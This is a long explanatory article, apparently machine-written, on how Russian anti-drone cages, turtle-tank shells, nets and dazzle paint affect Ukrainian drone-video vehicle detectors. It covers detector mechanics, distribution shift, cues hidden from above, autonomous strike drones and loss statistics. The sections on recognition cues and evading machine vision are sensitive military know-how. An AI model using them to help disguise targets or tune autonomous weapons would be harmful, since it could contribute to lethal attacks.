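# Improvised Russian vehicle modifications and Ukrainian vehicle-recognition models

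## How drone-video detectors recognise vehicles, and what distribution shift means

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russian forces have repeatedly changed how their vehicles look. Crews fixed frames of bars, mesh or netting above their tanks to stop drones (anti-drone cages, or "cope cages" in internet slang). Some later covered almost the whole tank with a shed-like metal shell, creating what observers called turtle tanks. Assault troops began using civilian cars, motorcycles and buggies, and in 2026 some trucks appeared with zebra stripes. Over the same years, Ukrainian developers built software that recognises vehicles in drone video and trained it on images of vehicles as they looked at the time.

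In August 2026 the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* reported that Ukrainian units use more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems to strike targets, and that more than 200 companies make AI-enabled drones. No public source seems to compare a Ukrainian model's accuracy on bare tanks with its accuracy on the same tanks under cages. Any estimate of how much the cages reduce accuracy therefore has to rely on indirect evidence, and it helps to know what recognition software does with an image.

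### From a video frame to boxes, classes and scores

A detector is a model that draws a box around each object it finds in an image and gives each box a class, such as "tank" or "truck", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. It processes video one frame at a time. According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), a detector on a quadcopter may process around 30 frames a second and pass its boxes to a tracker, which follows each object from frame to frame. A planner then updates the drone's path about ten times a second.

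Many real-time detectors belong to the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family, which processes the whole frame in a single pass. The frame is represented as a grid of numbers, with one set of colour values per pixel. A convolutional neural network slides small filters across this grid. Each filter produces a new grid, called a feature map, with high numbers wherever the pixels match the filter's pattern. Early filters typically respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to combinations of those, such as a row of wheels or the line where a turret meets a hull.

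*Tracking Feral Horses in Aerial Video Using Oriented Bounding Boxes* (2026), a non-military study of drone footage, describes the remaining steps for one recent version, YOLO11. The network builds its feature maps at three scales, for large, medium and small objects, which matters in aerial footage because a distant vehicle may cover only a few dozen pixels. At each position on the maps, the model computes the distances to the four sides of a possible box, a score for whether any object is there, and a probability for each class. It multiplies the last two to get the confidence score. The software then discards every box whose score falls below a set confidence threshold. Several neighbouring positions usually produce a box for the same vehicle, so a final step keeps the best of the overlapping boxes and deletes the rest.

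A rival design, DETR, is built on the transformer, the type of network behind language models. As *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) explains, DETR relates the features of all parts of the image to one another and matches them against a set of learned queries, each of which can yield one object. DETR also outputs boxes, classes and scores, so a threshold applies here too.

Ukrainian drone makers have less computing power to work with than most users of such models, because the model has to run on a cheap chip in flight. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, interviewed officials and manufacturers for *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. It found that companies train small models on small datasets, which they can update quickly. A small dataset presumably contains fewer unusual variants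 of each vehicle.

### What labelled images teach

A detector learns to recognise a tank from labelled examples rather than from a definition written into the code. People draw boxes around the objects in thousands of images and label each box with a class. The training program compares the model's output with those labels and calculates a penalty for the errors. *YOLO for Knowledge Extraction from Vehicle Images* (2025) lists these errors as a box in the wrong place, a wrong class, and a wrong report of whether an object is present. After each batch of images, the program adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to make the penalty on that batch slightly smaller. Over many rounds, the weights come to reflect whatever patterns separated the classes in the training images. If nearly every tank in those images has a visible turret and green paint, the model can come to rely on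 both features to identify tanks.

The penalty for false objects also applies when the model detects a real vehicle that an annotator missed. If an annotator mistakes a turtle tank for a farm shed and leaves it unmarked, training lowers the score for that shape, and the model becomes worse at finding turtle tanks than it would have been without that image.

Researchers disagree about which visual cues these networks use most. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) tested a standard network on a picture of a cat with its surface replaced by elephant skin. The network answered "Indian elephant" with 64 percent confidence, and "cat" was not among its top three answers. The paper concluded that such networks classify largely by texture, whereas people go by shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) objected that forcing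 a choice between two conflicting cues confounds the result. They instead suppressed shape, texture and colour in a controlled way and measured how much performance fell. They found that convolutional networks depend mostly on local shape, meaning small contours rather than the whole outline, though newer designs and training methods considerably reduced this dependence. Models for satellite and aerial imagery relied more on texture.

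A cage should make recognition harder on either account, because it hides or cuts across the small contours of the turret and hatches and lays a mesh pattern over the surface. The vehicle's general size and lower hull may remain usable as cues. But neither study tested military vehicles, and low-altitude drone video falls somewhere between ordinary photographs and satellite images, so this is an inference about which cues a cage disturbs and doesn't measure how much it disturbs them.

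### Threshold, recall and precision in an invented example

Suppose a detector gives an uncovered tank an object score of 0.90 and a probability of 0.91 for the class "tank". Their product, the final score, is 0.82. The crew then fits a cage. The object score drops to 0.75 because part of the outline now blends into the trees, and the class probability drops to 0.55 because the turret no longer resembles the turrets in the training set. The final score is now 0.41. With a threshold of 0.5, the software reports the uncovered tank but silently drops the caged one, even though the network produced a box in the right place.

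Lowering the threshold to 0.4 makes the detector report the caged tank again, along with everything else that scores between 0.4 and 0.5. For example, a clip might show ten tanks, eight bare and two caged, with the same scores as above. The detector might also label a wrecked tractor as a tank at 0.55, and a hay trailer, a barn roof and a patch of shadow at between 0.4 and 0.5. Recall is the share of real targets that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its reports that are correct.

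| Tanks in the clip | Threshold | Tanks found | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bare, 2 caged | 0.5 | 8 | 1 | 80% | 89% |
| 8 bare, 2 caged | 0.4 | 10 | 4 | 100% | 71% |
| 2 bare, 8 caged | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 20% | 67% |
| 2 bare, 8 caged | 0.4 | 10 | 4 | 100% | 71% |

Recall falls from 80 percent in the top row to 20 percent in the third only because more crews have fitted cages, with no change to the model. If c is the share of tanks with cages, overall recall is (1 − c) × recall on bare tanks + c × recall on caged tanks. A single published recall figure therefore means little unless the publisher also gives the share of modified vehicles among the test images.

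The example makes lowering the threshold look more effective than it would be in practice. Real scores vary, and some caged tanks would score 0.2 or produce no box at all. Others might get a confident box with the wrong label, such as "truck" at 0.6, which changing the threshold can't correct. How low a developer can set the threshold also depends on who or what acts on the false alarms. An analyst watching reconnaissance video can quickly dismiss a barn roof mistaken for a vehicle, but a drone that attacks because of the same error is wasted on the barn or kills whoever is inside.

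### Three kinds of distribution shift

The caged tank is an instance of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. The usual notation writes x for an image and y for its correct label. P(x, y) then stands for how often each pairing of image and label occurs, and distribution shift means that P(x, y) in use differs from P(x, y) in training. There are two ways to split this quantity:

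P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

P(y | x) is the probability of a label given an image, and P(x | y) is the probability of an image given a label. The types of shift differ in which of these factors changes.

In appearance shift (technically, covariate shift), the class stays the same but looks different, so P(x) changes while P(y | x) does not. The cage is the standard example. Images of tanks under mesh become common, but a competent person still labels each one "tank". A model can fail on these images because training fits its version of P(y | x) only to the kinds of image in the training set, and its output for images far from those is extrapolation. The most extreme cases are out-of-distribution vehicles, which are unlike anything in the training data, as a turtle tank probably is for a model trained in 2022.

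Class-mix shift (label shift) changes the proportions of the classes but not how each class looks, so P(y) changes while P(x | y) stays the same. Russian troops switching from armoured carriers to buggies would be an example, provided the model already has both classes. Suppose a blurred shape fits a buggy and a light armoured vehicle equally well. If the training set held nine armoured vehicles for every buggy, the probability of "armoured" is 90 percent. If the front line now has three buggies for every armoured vehicle, that probability should be 25 percent. A developer who knows the new proportions can correct for this by arithmetic, without collecting new images. The mix also affects precision. If a detector finds ten bare tanks and raises one false alarm, its precision is 91 percent; if it finds one tank and raises the same false alarm, its precision is 50 percent.

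Meaning shift (concept shift) occurs when the same image now needs a different label, so P(y | x) itself changes. A civilian car almost always carried civilians in 2022, but on a certain road in 2025 it may carry an assault group. More footage of cars does not help unless someone also rewrites the labelling rules, and sometimes no rule is enough, because a frame of a closed car does not show who is inside. The ZIR targeting kit, a Ukrainian product in the CSIS study, identifies civilian automobiles and minivans as well as tanks and artillery, but correctly identifying a car does not establish whether it is a lawful target.

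Changes on the battlefield often mix these types. An assault group riding in a car with a welded cage changes the class proportions, the meaning of the class and the vehicle's appearance at once. The type of shift also depends on how developers define their classes. If they make "caged tank" a separate class and gather enough examples, a later spread of cages becomes a change in class proportions, which is much easier to handle.

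### Finding a target, holding a lock, steering by terrain

Press reports tend to use "AI targeting" for three functions that the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine distinguishes: navigating without satellites, recognising objects, and engaging a target the drone has locked on to. Changes to a vehicle affect these functions very differently.

Navigation by terrain hardly involves vehicles. The long-range drones in the CSIS study follow routes of more than 1,000 waypoints, and an onboard computer works out the drone's position by comparing the view below with stored satellite and terrain data. A cage on a tank along the route doesn't affect that comparison.

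Target lock starts after a person has recognised the target. With VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian guidance system, the pilot flies to the area, searches the video and confirms the target by eye, then switches on the lock. The drone tracks the selected point and flies into it, even if the vehicle is moving at up to 80 km/h. A module from another company, The Fourth Law, works similarly. The pilot flips a switch, a red square closes around a truck on the screen, and one algorithm tracks the truck while another flies the drone.

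The simplest tracker of this kind stores the patch of image inside the square and searches the next frame for the closest match, updating the stored patch as it goes. It compares a caged tank with the same caged tank a thirtieth of a second earlier. It doesn't use the class "tank", and would follow another kind of object just as well if the pilot selected one. A new appearance therefore mainly harms recognition, which depends on resemblance to old training images. However, The Fourth Law's module also uses a neural network to refine the target's boundaries during the approach, and an odd shape could disturb that step, depending on the network's training data.

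When a detector passes its detections to a tracker, it needs to detect a vehicle only once. Suppose a caged tank's detection score crosses the threshold in 20 percent of frames. Neighbouring frames look almost the same, so misses tend to repeat. The chance of detecting the tank at least once in a second of video at 30 frames per second is therefore lower than the 1 − 0.8³⁰, or 99.9 percent, that independent frames would give. A drone that circles to get a new angle can still detect some vehicles that frame-by-frame recall would count as missed.

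The field's terms blur the distinctions between detection, classification and tracking. CSIS defines automatic target recognition as all three together. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) defines machine vision as image recognition that lets a drone memorise a target's image and lock on to it, which is mostly tracking.

### What drones could do in mid-2025 and in late 2026

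The institute, another Washington think tank, published that paper on 2 June 2025. Its analysts judged that neither side had yet used drones with AI or machine learning at scale. Drones with machine vision could stay locked on a moving target after losing contact with the pilot, but they relied on people to tell targets apart. If this is right, most strike drones at that date had little onboard recognition software for a cage to confuse. The vulnerable software was used to analyse reconnaissance video, where the military's Vezha system was already using Avengers, the Defence Ministry's computer-vision platform, to pick out targets.

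Even locking on to a target was unreliable. In footage from January 2024, a Russian Lancet-3 attack drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved into a pile of debris at the last moment. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years told journalists in May 2025 that it was still "raw". The cameras on first-person-view (FPV) drones, small craft that pilots fly by video feed, could not recognise targets at 500 metres, and the drones had trouble homing in on moving targets.

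CSIS had reported more optimistic recognition ranges, averaging 1 km in combat and reaching up to 2 km in ideal conditions. Some of the gap may exist because many of its sources sell these systems. Cameras probably explain part of it too. Many FPV drones still carried cheap analogue cameras with poor resolution, and a vehicle at twice the distance covers a quarter of the pixels.

By September 2026, drones had at least partly overcome the 500-metre problem. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* describes a trial the ministry ran with Brave1, the government's defence-technology cluster. Each drone had to fly 2 km, detect and acquire a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six of seven companies managed this at least twice in three attempts. The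 ministry also said that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, but did not give the starting number.

With only three attempts, a module that hits 50% of the time would pass the test 50% of the time, and one that hits 80% of the time would still fail about 10% of the time. The trial also tested guidance more than recognition. According to LB.ua's *Brave1 explains how it tests drone auto-targeting on moving ground targets* (2026), the drones had to acquire the target independently, but the companies knew that a vehicle would be there. The published accounts mention no cage, net or unusual paint on it.

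Some drones can find and choose their own targets. Сизов (2026), in *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник*, retold an account that the Ukrainian drone maker Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi gave *New Scientist* of an early trial near Bakhmut about two years before. Drones that had lost contact with their operators searched an area, selected targets and attacked. Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026) quotes Kokhanovskyi as calling it a test that never went into wider use. On the Russian side, Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reported that Ukrainian investigators had recovered a small Nvidia computer with readable object-recognition software from a wreck. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, wrote on 5 December that some Russian designs can now find, select and strike targets without an operator. Ukraine's ministry maintains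 that in its own forces a person still decides whether to strike.

Many Ukrainian strike drones leave recognition to the pilot. Fibre-optic drones trail a cable that Russian jammers cannot interrupt, so the pilot can keep control and a clear picture up to impact. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that they make up 70 percent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth.

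## Photographs and drone video of caged and shed-covered tanks

The first roof cages appeared before the full-scale invasion, so a collection of Russian tank images gathered in 2022 would have included some caged tanks. Sheet-metal shells first appeared in 2024, so training sets from the start of the war do not include them.

### Roof cages, logs and mesh, 2021 to early 2024

Ripley (2022), a reporter for the defence publisher Janes, dated the first mesh screens on T-72B3 tanks to the summer of 2021. That November, a TikTok clip from Crimea showed a T-80 struggling through mud under a slatted metal roof that Vice compared to a garden table. Newdick (2021), in *Russian T-80 Tank With Improvised Anti-Drone Armor Reportedly Appears In Crimea*, found no standard design. Units seemed to be making their own cages, and had left some parts unpainted. In December, Russian television filmed airborne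 troops' T-72B3s on a Crimean training range. Each had a single flat screen, whereas some cages from earlier in the year had a sturdier frame that tapered towards the front.

These cages covered little more than the turret. From directly overhead, a flat rectangle appears in place of the rounded turret roof and its hatches, but the barrel still sticks out in front and the hull keeps its usual outline.

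After the invasion began, truck crews armoured their vehicles with whatever they could find. *Desperate Russian Rear-Area Troops Are Armoring Their Vehicles With Wood Logs* (Payne, 2022) reports that by 5 March, KamAZ trucks carrying bridge sections had logs stacked on the front bumper, probably to shield the radiator from small-arms fire. It also describes a captured T-72 with sandbags on its turret. A month later, *Russia’s Increasingly Bizarre “Artisanal” Armor Looks More Mad Max Than Major Power* (Newdick, 2022) described a truck with what seemed to be the transmission cover of an armoured carrier across its nose, and others near Kharkiv with metal plates cut to fit the cab. Most of this armour protected the front of the truck, so in video from a drone overhead, the cab roof and load bed would have looked much like those of any other truck.

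In 2023 crews built larger cages and also fitted them to rocket launchers and old T-62 tanks. The War Zone's *Russian Tank With ‘Cope Cage’ Covered In Explosive Reactive Armor Emerges* described a T-72B3 with explosive bricks laid on top of its screen, which made the see-through mesh closer to a solid slab. By August, Russian firms were showing factory-made versions at an arms fair outside Moscow, according to The War Zone's *‘Cope Cages’ Go Mainstream At Russia’s Arms Bazaar* (2023). These had roofs of mesh and corrugated metal on tubular poles. More mesh could hang down the sides, and mesh also closed the gap between turret and hull. On an armoured ambulance, the cage covered the vehicle's whole length.

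Kyiv Post reported in April 2024 that such screens had multiplied since late 2023, as Ukrainian units short of artillery shells turned to FPV drones. Its pictures included a T-62 under camouflage nets and a T-72 with log-backed screens. Nets change the view from above more than a roof cage does, because they cover the turret and also soften the hull's straight edges.

### Turtle tanks, April to June 2024

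Footage from a Ukrainian observation drone, posted online on 8 April 2024, showed a Russian tank, covered by what looked like a steel shed, leading a column of armoured vehicles towards Krasnohorivka, near Donetsk. Rogoway (2024) reported it the same day in *Bizarre ‘Turtle Tank’ Appears In Ukraine With Shell Covering It Nearly Completely*. Close-up video from a garage showed a crude trapezoidal structure and a mine plough at the front. The Armourer's Bench, a website that logged the sightings almost daily, identified four corner posts supporting a frame, and a white panel that may have come from a van's roof.

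Retraining lag is the time from this date until a model that recognises the new form is in use. Business Insider's *A Russian tank was seen charging into battle* (2024) dates the upload to 9 April, and Kyiv Post places the battle in the first week of that month. United24 Media's later *The Turtle Tank, Russia's Giant Leap Backwards* places the vehicle's first appearance in Russia's Kharkiv offensive. That offensive began around 10 May, when The Armourer's Bench had already logged more than a dozen sightings, so retraining lag should be measured from the April date.

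The shells soon varied widely. By 16 April there was a taller one with an eight-antenna radio jammer on its roof. *New Russian ‘Turtle Tank’ Emerges On The Battlefield, Features Electronic Warfare System* (Trevithick, 2024) describes it as the third in about a week. Later that month observers saw a red corrugated shell under a camouflage net and another with a painted camouflage pattern. Two T-62s photographed around the start of May had chain-link and gratings where others had sheet metal. On 5 May a tank appeared with cages covering the outside of its shell. *New Russian Turtle Tank With Cage-Like Armor Emerges On Ukrainian Battlefield* (Parken, 2024) likens it to a porcupine. Crews also put shells on infantry fighting vehicles, tracked carriers and at least one damaged tank that mechanics had converted to carry troops by removing its turret.

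In *Ode to the Turtle Tank*, the retired Australian general Mick Ryan (2024) sorted these into generations. Generation 0 is the cages and camouflage used until April 2024, generation 1 is the bare shell, generation 2 is the shell with a jammer, and generation 3 is the shell with extra cages and a mine roller. The photographed vehicles do not fit this scheme neatly. On 17 June Ukrainian troops captured a turtle tank intact for the first time. It was among the crudest yet seen, with rusty sheets, scraps in several old paint colours, fence wire and rubber matting, and it had no mine-clearing gear.

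Turtle tanks varied so much that developers could not cover them all by adding a single design to the training set. A model trained on the smooth shells seen in April might not recognise the porcupine version seen in May. A shell built on a troop carrier may also look almost the same from above as one built on a tank.

Two years later, the older forms were still in use alongside newer ones. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) lists increasingly complicated cages, turtle tanks, nets and arrays of spikes on vehicles of both armies. A Ukrainian model therefore can't identify a tank as Russian by its cage.

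### What a camera above can still make out

Armies train soldiers to recognise vehicles from a few parts. Army Battle Lab's *Know Your Enemy* (2026), an Australian Army recognition aid, lists these as wheels or tracks, hull, armament and turret. A full shell hides most of the hull, armament and turret. That leaves the tracks, but the Army Study Guide, an American training site, calls them difficult to rely on because grass, dirt and dust often obscure them.

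The entries below are untested inferences from the published images. They describe cues that people use, and a detector may have learned others.

| Form | Lost from above | Still visible | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof cage | Turret roof and hatches | Barrel, hull outline, engine deck, tracks | Flat rectangle over the turret |
| Fuller cage with mesh or nets | Most of the turret; under nets, the hull edges too | General size, often the barrel, parts of the tracks | Mesh texture, corrugated strips, blurred edges |
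| Sheet-metal shell | Turret, hatches, hull outline, often the barrel | Lower tracks from the side, mine plough, dust, movement, heat | Large flat roof, larger shadow, sometimes a jammer |

How much of the turret a roof cage hides depends on the drone's angle. If the screen stands a metre above the turret and the camera looks down at 45 degrees, the screen appears shifted about a metre away from the camera, and the near side of the turret comes into view. A circling drone would see a different part of the turret from each side. A shell with steel walls leaves no such gap, but many early ones were open at the front, where the South China Morning Post noted that the gun stuck out like a turtle's head.

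Distance also affects how mesh looks on video. A T-72's hull is about seven metres long. If it spans 70 pixels, each pixel covers ten centimetres, which is wider than the holes in ordinary chain-link fencing. At that range the mesh has no visible texture and only dulls the turret behind it. Once the drone is close enough for the hull to span several hundred pixels, the wires appear as a distinct pattern. A detector could therefore have too little detail to work with early in an approach, and later have to recognise the tank through an unfamiliar pattern of wires.

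The shell makes the tank taller, so its shadow is longer. With the sun 30 degrees above the horizon, every extra metre of height adds about 1.7 metres of shadow. The shadow also has a straight edge where a bare tank's would show the bump of the turret. A model would associate straight edges and a flat roof with a building, and soldiers on both sides came to call these vehicles sheds.

A person watching the video would soon recognize a shed-covered tank as a vehicle because it moves. A detector that analyzes each frame separately can't use that movement, but a single frame can show the dust the tank raises. It can also show the mine plough or roller that most of the early turtle tanks carried, though this helps the detector only if its training images included enough examples.

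A vehicle's heat is harder to hide than its shape. O'Kane and O'Connor tested software that taught 109 soldiers at Fort Hood in Texas the shape and position of vehicles' hot spots, mainly the engine and exhaust. The soldiers' recognition of combat vehicles improved significantly. A shell over the engine deck probably blurs or moves some of those spots without removing the heat. Thermal footage that a Ukrainian brigade released on 2 May 2024 showed the outline of a turtle tank's shell, but The Armourer's Bench could make out little of how it was built. A camouflage wrap shown at the 2023 arms fair was a more deliberate attempt to reduce heat signatures, but how well it worked is unclear.

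Even specialists with time to study the footage had trouble identifying the vehicles under the cages and sheds. Army Recognition (2024), a defence news site, found it "nearly impossible" to identify the tank filmed on 16 April and assumed it was a T-72 because that was the most common Russian model. In *Ukraine Captures Its First Russian Turtle Tank*, Altman (2024) could not tell from the first videos which tank variant Ukrainian troops had captured in June. It turned out to be a T-62M. Another vehicle, which its Russian promoters called the Scorpion, had no visible gun. The Ukrainian analysts of CyberBoroshno took it for an unusual MT-LB, a light tracked carrier, but The Armourer's Bench thought it was more likely a T-62M.

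In all these cases the analysts knew the vehicle was military and were unsure only of its type. If detectors behave similarly, which nobody has shown, they should identify a covered tank more reliably as a broad class such as "armoured vehicle" than as a narrow one such as "T-72". A detector might also miss vehicles that the analysts recognised as military, since the analysts could watch the vehicle move and knew what they were looking for.

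### Built to stop warheads

Russian crews built these structures as physical barriers to munitions. Most anti-tank warheads carried by drones use a shaped charge, which forms a jet of metal that penetrates best when the charge goes off at a certain distance from the armour. A screen can set it off too early. In a 2021 report, Newdick linked the first cages to the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, in which Azerbaijani drones destroyed many Armenian vehicles, and thought the cages might also interfere with Javelin missiles. FPV pilots then learned to fly in under the cages at shallow angles, and crews built the shells in response.

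Very few of the drones attacking these tanks in 2024 had recognition software, judging by the Institute for the Study of War's assessment a year later. Some builders also added markings that make little sense as disguise. For example, Russia's 40th Naval Infantry Brigade painted a large white V on the sides of its turtle tank and rings in the colours of the Russian flag on the barrel. Any effect the modifications had on a detector was therefore almost certainly unintended.

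Camouflage nets are a partial exception. Crews draped them over some cages and shells, and The Armourer's Bench thought they were meant to deceive human FPV pilots by making aiming harder. The zebra stripes painted on trucks in 2026 can't stop a warhead and seem intended to deceive machine vision instead.

The effect was accidental, so nobody was adjusting the shells to make it stronger. A builder who wanted to defeat recognition software would test designs against a detector and keep the ones that lowered its score. The turtle tank's builders had only the results of drone attacks to go by, and those favor thicker or more complete cover whether or not it makes the tank harder for a model to recognize.

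### What the crew gives up

The covering that protects a turtle tank also severely limits the crew's view. In video from inside the porcupine-like tank, a driver with an open hatch could see almost straight ahead but not to the front left or right. Other footage, apparently from the same tank, showed the driver steering by a monitor of the kind sold for car reversing cameras, connected to a camera pointed down between the mine rollers. One of the April turtle tanks made a wrong turn during an attack, probably because the crew could see so little.

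By most accounts, the crew of the tank captured in June had also lost their way. They reportedly followed a Ukrainian armoured carrier, and one of the tank crew got out to ask for directions.

Shells also restrict the gun. On that tank, rows of metal slats around the barrel kept it from moving independently, so the crew had to turn the whole vehicle to aim. Ukrainian sources said it carried no ammunition for the main gun. On another T-62, welders had joined the shell's frame to the turret, which locked the turret in place. The added weight and bulk slow the tank, and United24 Media points out that the crew would find it harder to escape after a serious hit.

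These drawbacks are acceptable for a tank that clears a path through a minefield at the head of a column, absorbs drone attacks and perhaps delivers infantry, but they would cripple one that needs to find and shoot at other tanks. Ryan therefore expected the design to be an evolutionary dead end. Roof cages have much smaller drawbacks, so they could spread to far more vehicles, and a detector that loses a little accuracy on every caged tank may miss more targets overall than one that fails completely on a few turtle tanks.

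### Which vehicles get photographed

The published images can't show how common any of these forms were. The first turtle tank became, in Business Insider's words, a "meme-like fascination", and people share pictures of turtle tanks far more readily than pictures of a plain T-72. Suppose 210 tanks go into action, ten of them with shells. If half the turtle tanks but only one in twenty of the others appear in published clips, the public sees five turtle tanks and ten ordinary ones. A third of the tanks in the clips then have shells, compared with less than 5 percent of those in the field.

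Both armies had reasons to release such footage. The Ukrainian military's news outlet published a tour of the captured tank that quickly drew more than 650,000 YouTube views, and Russian outlets showed turtle tanks being built and leading assaults. Ukrainian brigades mostly publish successful strikes, so vehicles that escaped are likely to be underrepresented. The same tank can also appear in several clips. The Armourer's Bench repeatedly matched new clips to vehicles it had already logged, and it was unsure whether the taller shell seen in mid-April belonged to a new tank or to the first one rebuilt. It warned that the available imagery showed only a fraction of what was happening at the front.

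This bias could affect models as well as readers. A developer who collected training images from social media would get too many pictures of turtle tanks, and many pictures taken from the ground or inside a workshop, which are views that reconnaissance drones never record. Developers with access to ordinary military drone video could avoid much of this bias.

A tank's survival is also weak evidence that it wasn't recognised. Kyiv Post reported that during the first Krasnohorivka attack, Ukrainian drones appeared not to attack the turtle tank, while at least six of the eight vehicles behind it were knocked out. But the paper also described a jammer on the tank's roof, and the pilots may have preferred easier targets. A Russian military channel later claimed that 40 drones had attacked the porcupine-like tank and only eight had damaged it, mostly because of jamming. If that is true, Ukrainian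 pilots had no trouble recognising it.

Published images show only the turtle tanks that somebody noticed. If a shell ever passed for a farm building in a reconnaissance video, both the software and the analyst would have missed the tank, and nobody would have shared the clip. To find such misses, people would have to go back through the full recordings, mark every vehicle by hand and compare their marks with the boxes and scores that the model produced at the time.

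## Loss counts and the move to cars, motorcycles and buggies

Published footage overrepresents odd-looking vehicles, so any estimate of how often drones film tanks, trucks or motorcycles has to start from counts of Russian vehicle losses. The most dramatic figure comes from *Scooters, Bikes, Cars and Golf Carts*, which the American war correspondent David Axe published in his newsletter, Trench Art, in late May 2025. Axe wrote that unarmoured vehicles made up 90 percent of Russian losses along the front line, up from 25 percent a year earlier.

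The article doesn't name who counted the losses. Its category is broad, covering all-terrain vehicles, motorcycles, compact cars, vans, trucks, buses and electric scooters. Armies have always lost trucks, so growth in this category doesn't necessarily mean that soldiers are attacking in new kinds of vehicle.

### Who counted

One likely source is the analyst Chris Jones, whose numbers Axe had used in Forbes two months earlier. Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025) summarises that article and gives Jones's totals. Russia lost roughly 375 vehicles in February 2024, about half of them tanks and fighting vehicles. In February 2025 it lost about 1,100, including 250 tanks and fighting vehicles. The share of other vehicles, which included some armoured trucks, therefore rose from about 50 to 77 percent. Losses of tanks and fighting vehicles also rose, by about 60.

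An increase from 77 percent in February 2025 to 90 percent in May is plausible. The earlier figure of 25 percent is harder to explain, because Jones had already found about 50 percent in February 2024. Either the mix shifted sharply towards armour that spring, or Axe took the two percentages from counts with different categories.

Andrew Perpetua, another analyst, searches social media for images of destroyed, damaged and abandoned vehicles. *The Russians Are Losing a Hundred Vehicles a Day* (Axe, 2024) describes one of his daily counts from that November. Of the 91 Russian losses in the count, 47 were armoured vehicles or howitzers and 44 (48 percent) were of other types. The count covers a single day during heavy armoured attacks in Russia's Kursk region, so it is weak evidence about the trend.

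The best-known archives of photographed losses can't show whether Russian forces moved to cars, motorcycles and buggies. Oryx (2022), whose running total The Insider put at more than 23,000 pieces of equipment, leaves out civilian vehicles. Warspotting, a similar volunteer project, has a class for transport but none for motorcycles or civilian cars. It also warns that its recorded dates may be months later than the actual losses.

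### The official series and the trucks of 2026

Ukraine's General Staff publishes daily totals of the Russian equipment it says its forces have destroyed or damaged. One category covers trucks, fuel tankers and other unarmoured vehicles. In *russian army suffers record losses in military vehicles* (2025), Ukraine's Ministry of Defence gave yearly totals for this category of 4,720 in 2022, 6,610 in 2023, 21,345 in 2024 and 32,681 in 2025 up to 24 October.

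*Russian Force Generation and Technological Adaptations Update May 7, 2025* (Evans, Trach and colleagues, 2025), an Institute for the Study of War (ISW) report, cites Ukrainian claims that Russia lost over 3,000 tanks and almost 9,000 armoured vehicles in 2024. By those figures, unarmoured vehicles would be about 64 percent of Russia's vehicle losses that year. The Odessa Journal reports losses of 217 tanks, 484 armoured fighting vehicles and 4,063 transport vehicles in April 2025, or 85 percent unarmoured. For May 2025, LB.ua's *War Math* (2025) gives average daily losses of 4 tanks, 10 armoured vehicles and 116 other vehicles, or 89 percent unarmoured.

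Axe may have taken his 90 percent from the General Staff, whose May figure is very close to it. But the 25 percent almost certainly came from somewhere else, since the General Staff's figures average 64 percent for 2024. The better-documented counts support a smaller change, from between half and two-thirds in 2024 to almost nine-tenths in May 2025.

It is also unclear how many of the 116 vehicles a day were motorcycles. Viktor Kevlyuk, the military analyst who wrote the LB.ua article, attributed the growth to the use of motorcycles and buggies in assaults. But he added that motorcycles formally belong to the army's armoured service rather than its automotive service, which leaves some doubt about where the General Staff counts them.

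The unarmoured share rose further the following winter. From December to February, Russia lost 322 tanks and 430 armoured vehicles, according to 112.ua's *Russian Military Suffers Nearly 93,000 Casualties and Heavy Equipment Losses* (2026), and about 4,000 trucks a month, according to Axe's *Losing 1000s of Trucks To Drone Hits, Russia Is Facing Logistical Dead-End* (2026). These figures put the unarmoured share at about 94 percent. Truck losses then rose to slightly more than 6,000 in March, around 6,500 in April and nearly 7,000 in May 2026.

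Axe attributes the spring increase to a Ukrainian campaign against supply trucks up to 200 km behind the front, carried out partly with drones that have onboard targeting software. The 2026 figures therefore mostly reflect where Ukraine chose to strike and are weak evidence of what Russian assault troops were riding, but they do make trucks a much more important class for a detector to recognize.

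All the General Staff's numbers are claims by one side in the war. Euromaidan Press noted in early 2026 that the General Staff reports nearly 24,000 Russian infantry carriers struck, while open-source trackers can confirm at least 9,200 lost. Some of the gap consists of vehicles that were damaged but not lost, or that nobody photographed. Overcounting changes each vehicle class's share of the total only if it is worse for some classes than for others, and nobody outside the General Staff can check whether it is.

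A separate official series counts only hits recorded on video. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *“Army of Drones Bonus” program delivers results* reported 62,000 drone hits on light vehicles and 29,000 on heavy vehicles in 2025, so 68 percent were on light vehicles. But according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores*, the heavy category includes artillery and the light one includes ammunition stores. The series may also count a truck twice if two drones hit it. The ministry's *Record number of russian drones destroyed and increased maritime strikes* (2026) gave results for August 2026 without breaking them down by vehicle type.

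### Lost vehicles and vehicles in use

Russian commanders used much less armour from the spring of 2025. Euromaidan Press' *Russia parked the tanks in 2025—and gained 30% more ground* (2026) cites Warspotting's finding that daily losses halved around the start of May, to fewer than eight, and stayed at that level for the rest of the year. The General Staff's count of tank losses also halved in May, from seven or eight a day to four, and its count of other armoured vehicles fell from about 16 to 10. If armour losses had stayed at the earlier rate, the unarmoured share that month would have been 83 percent instead of 89.

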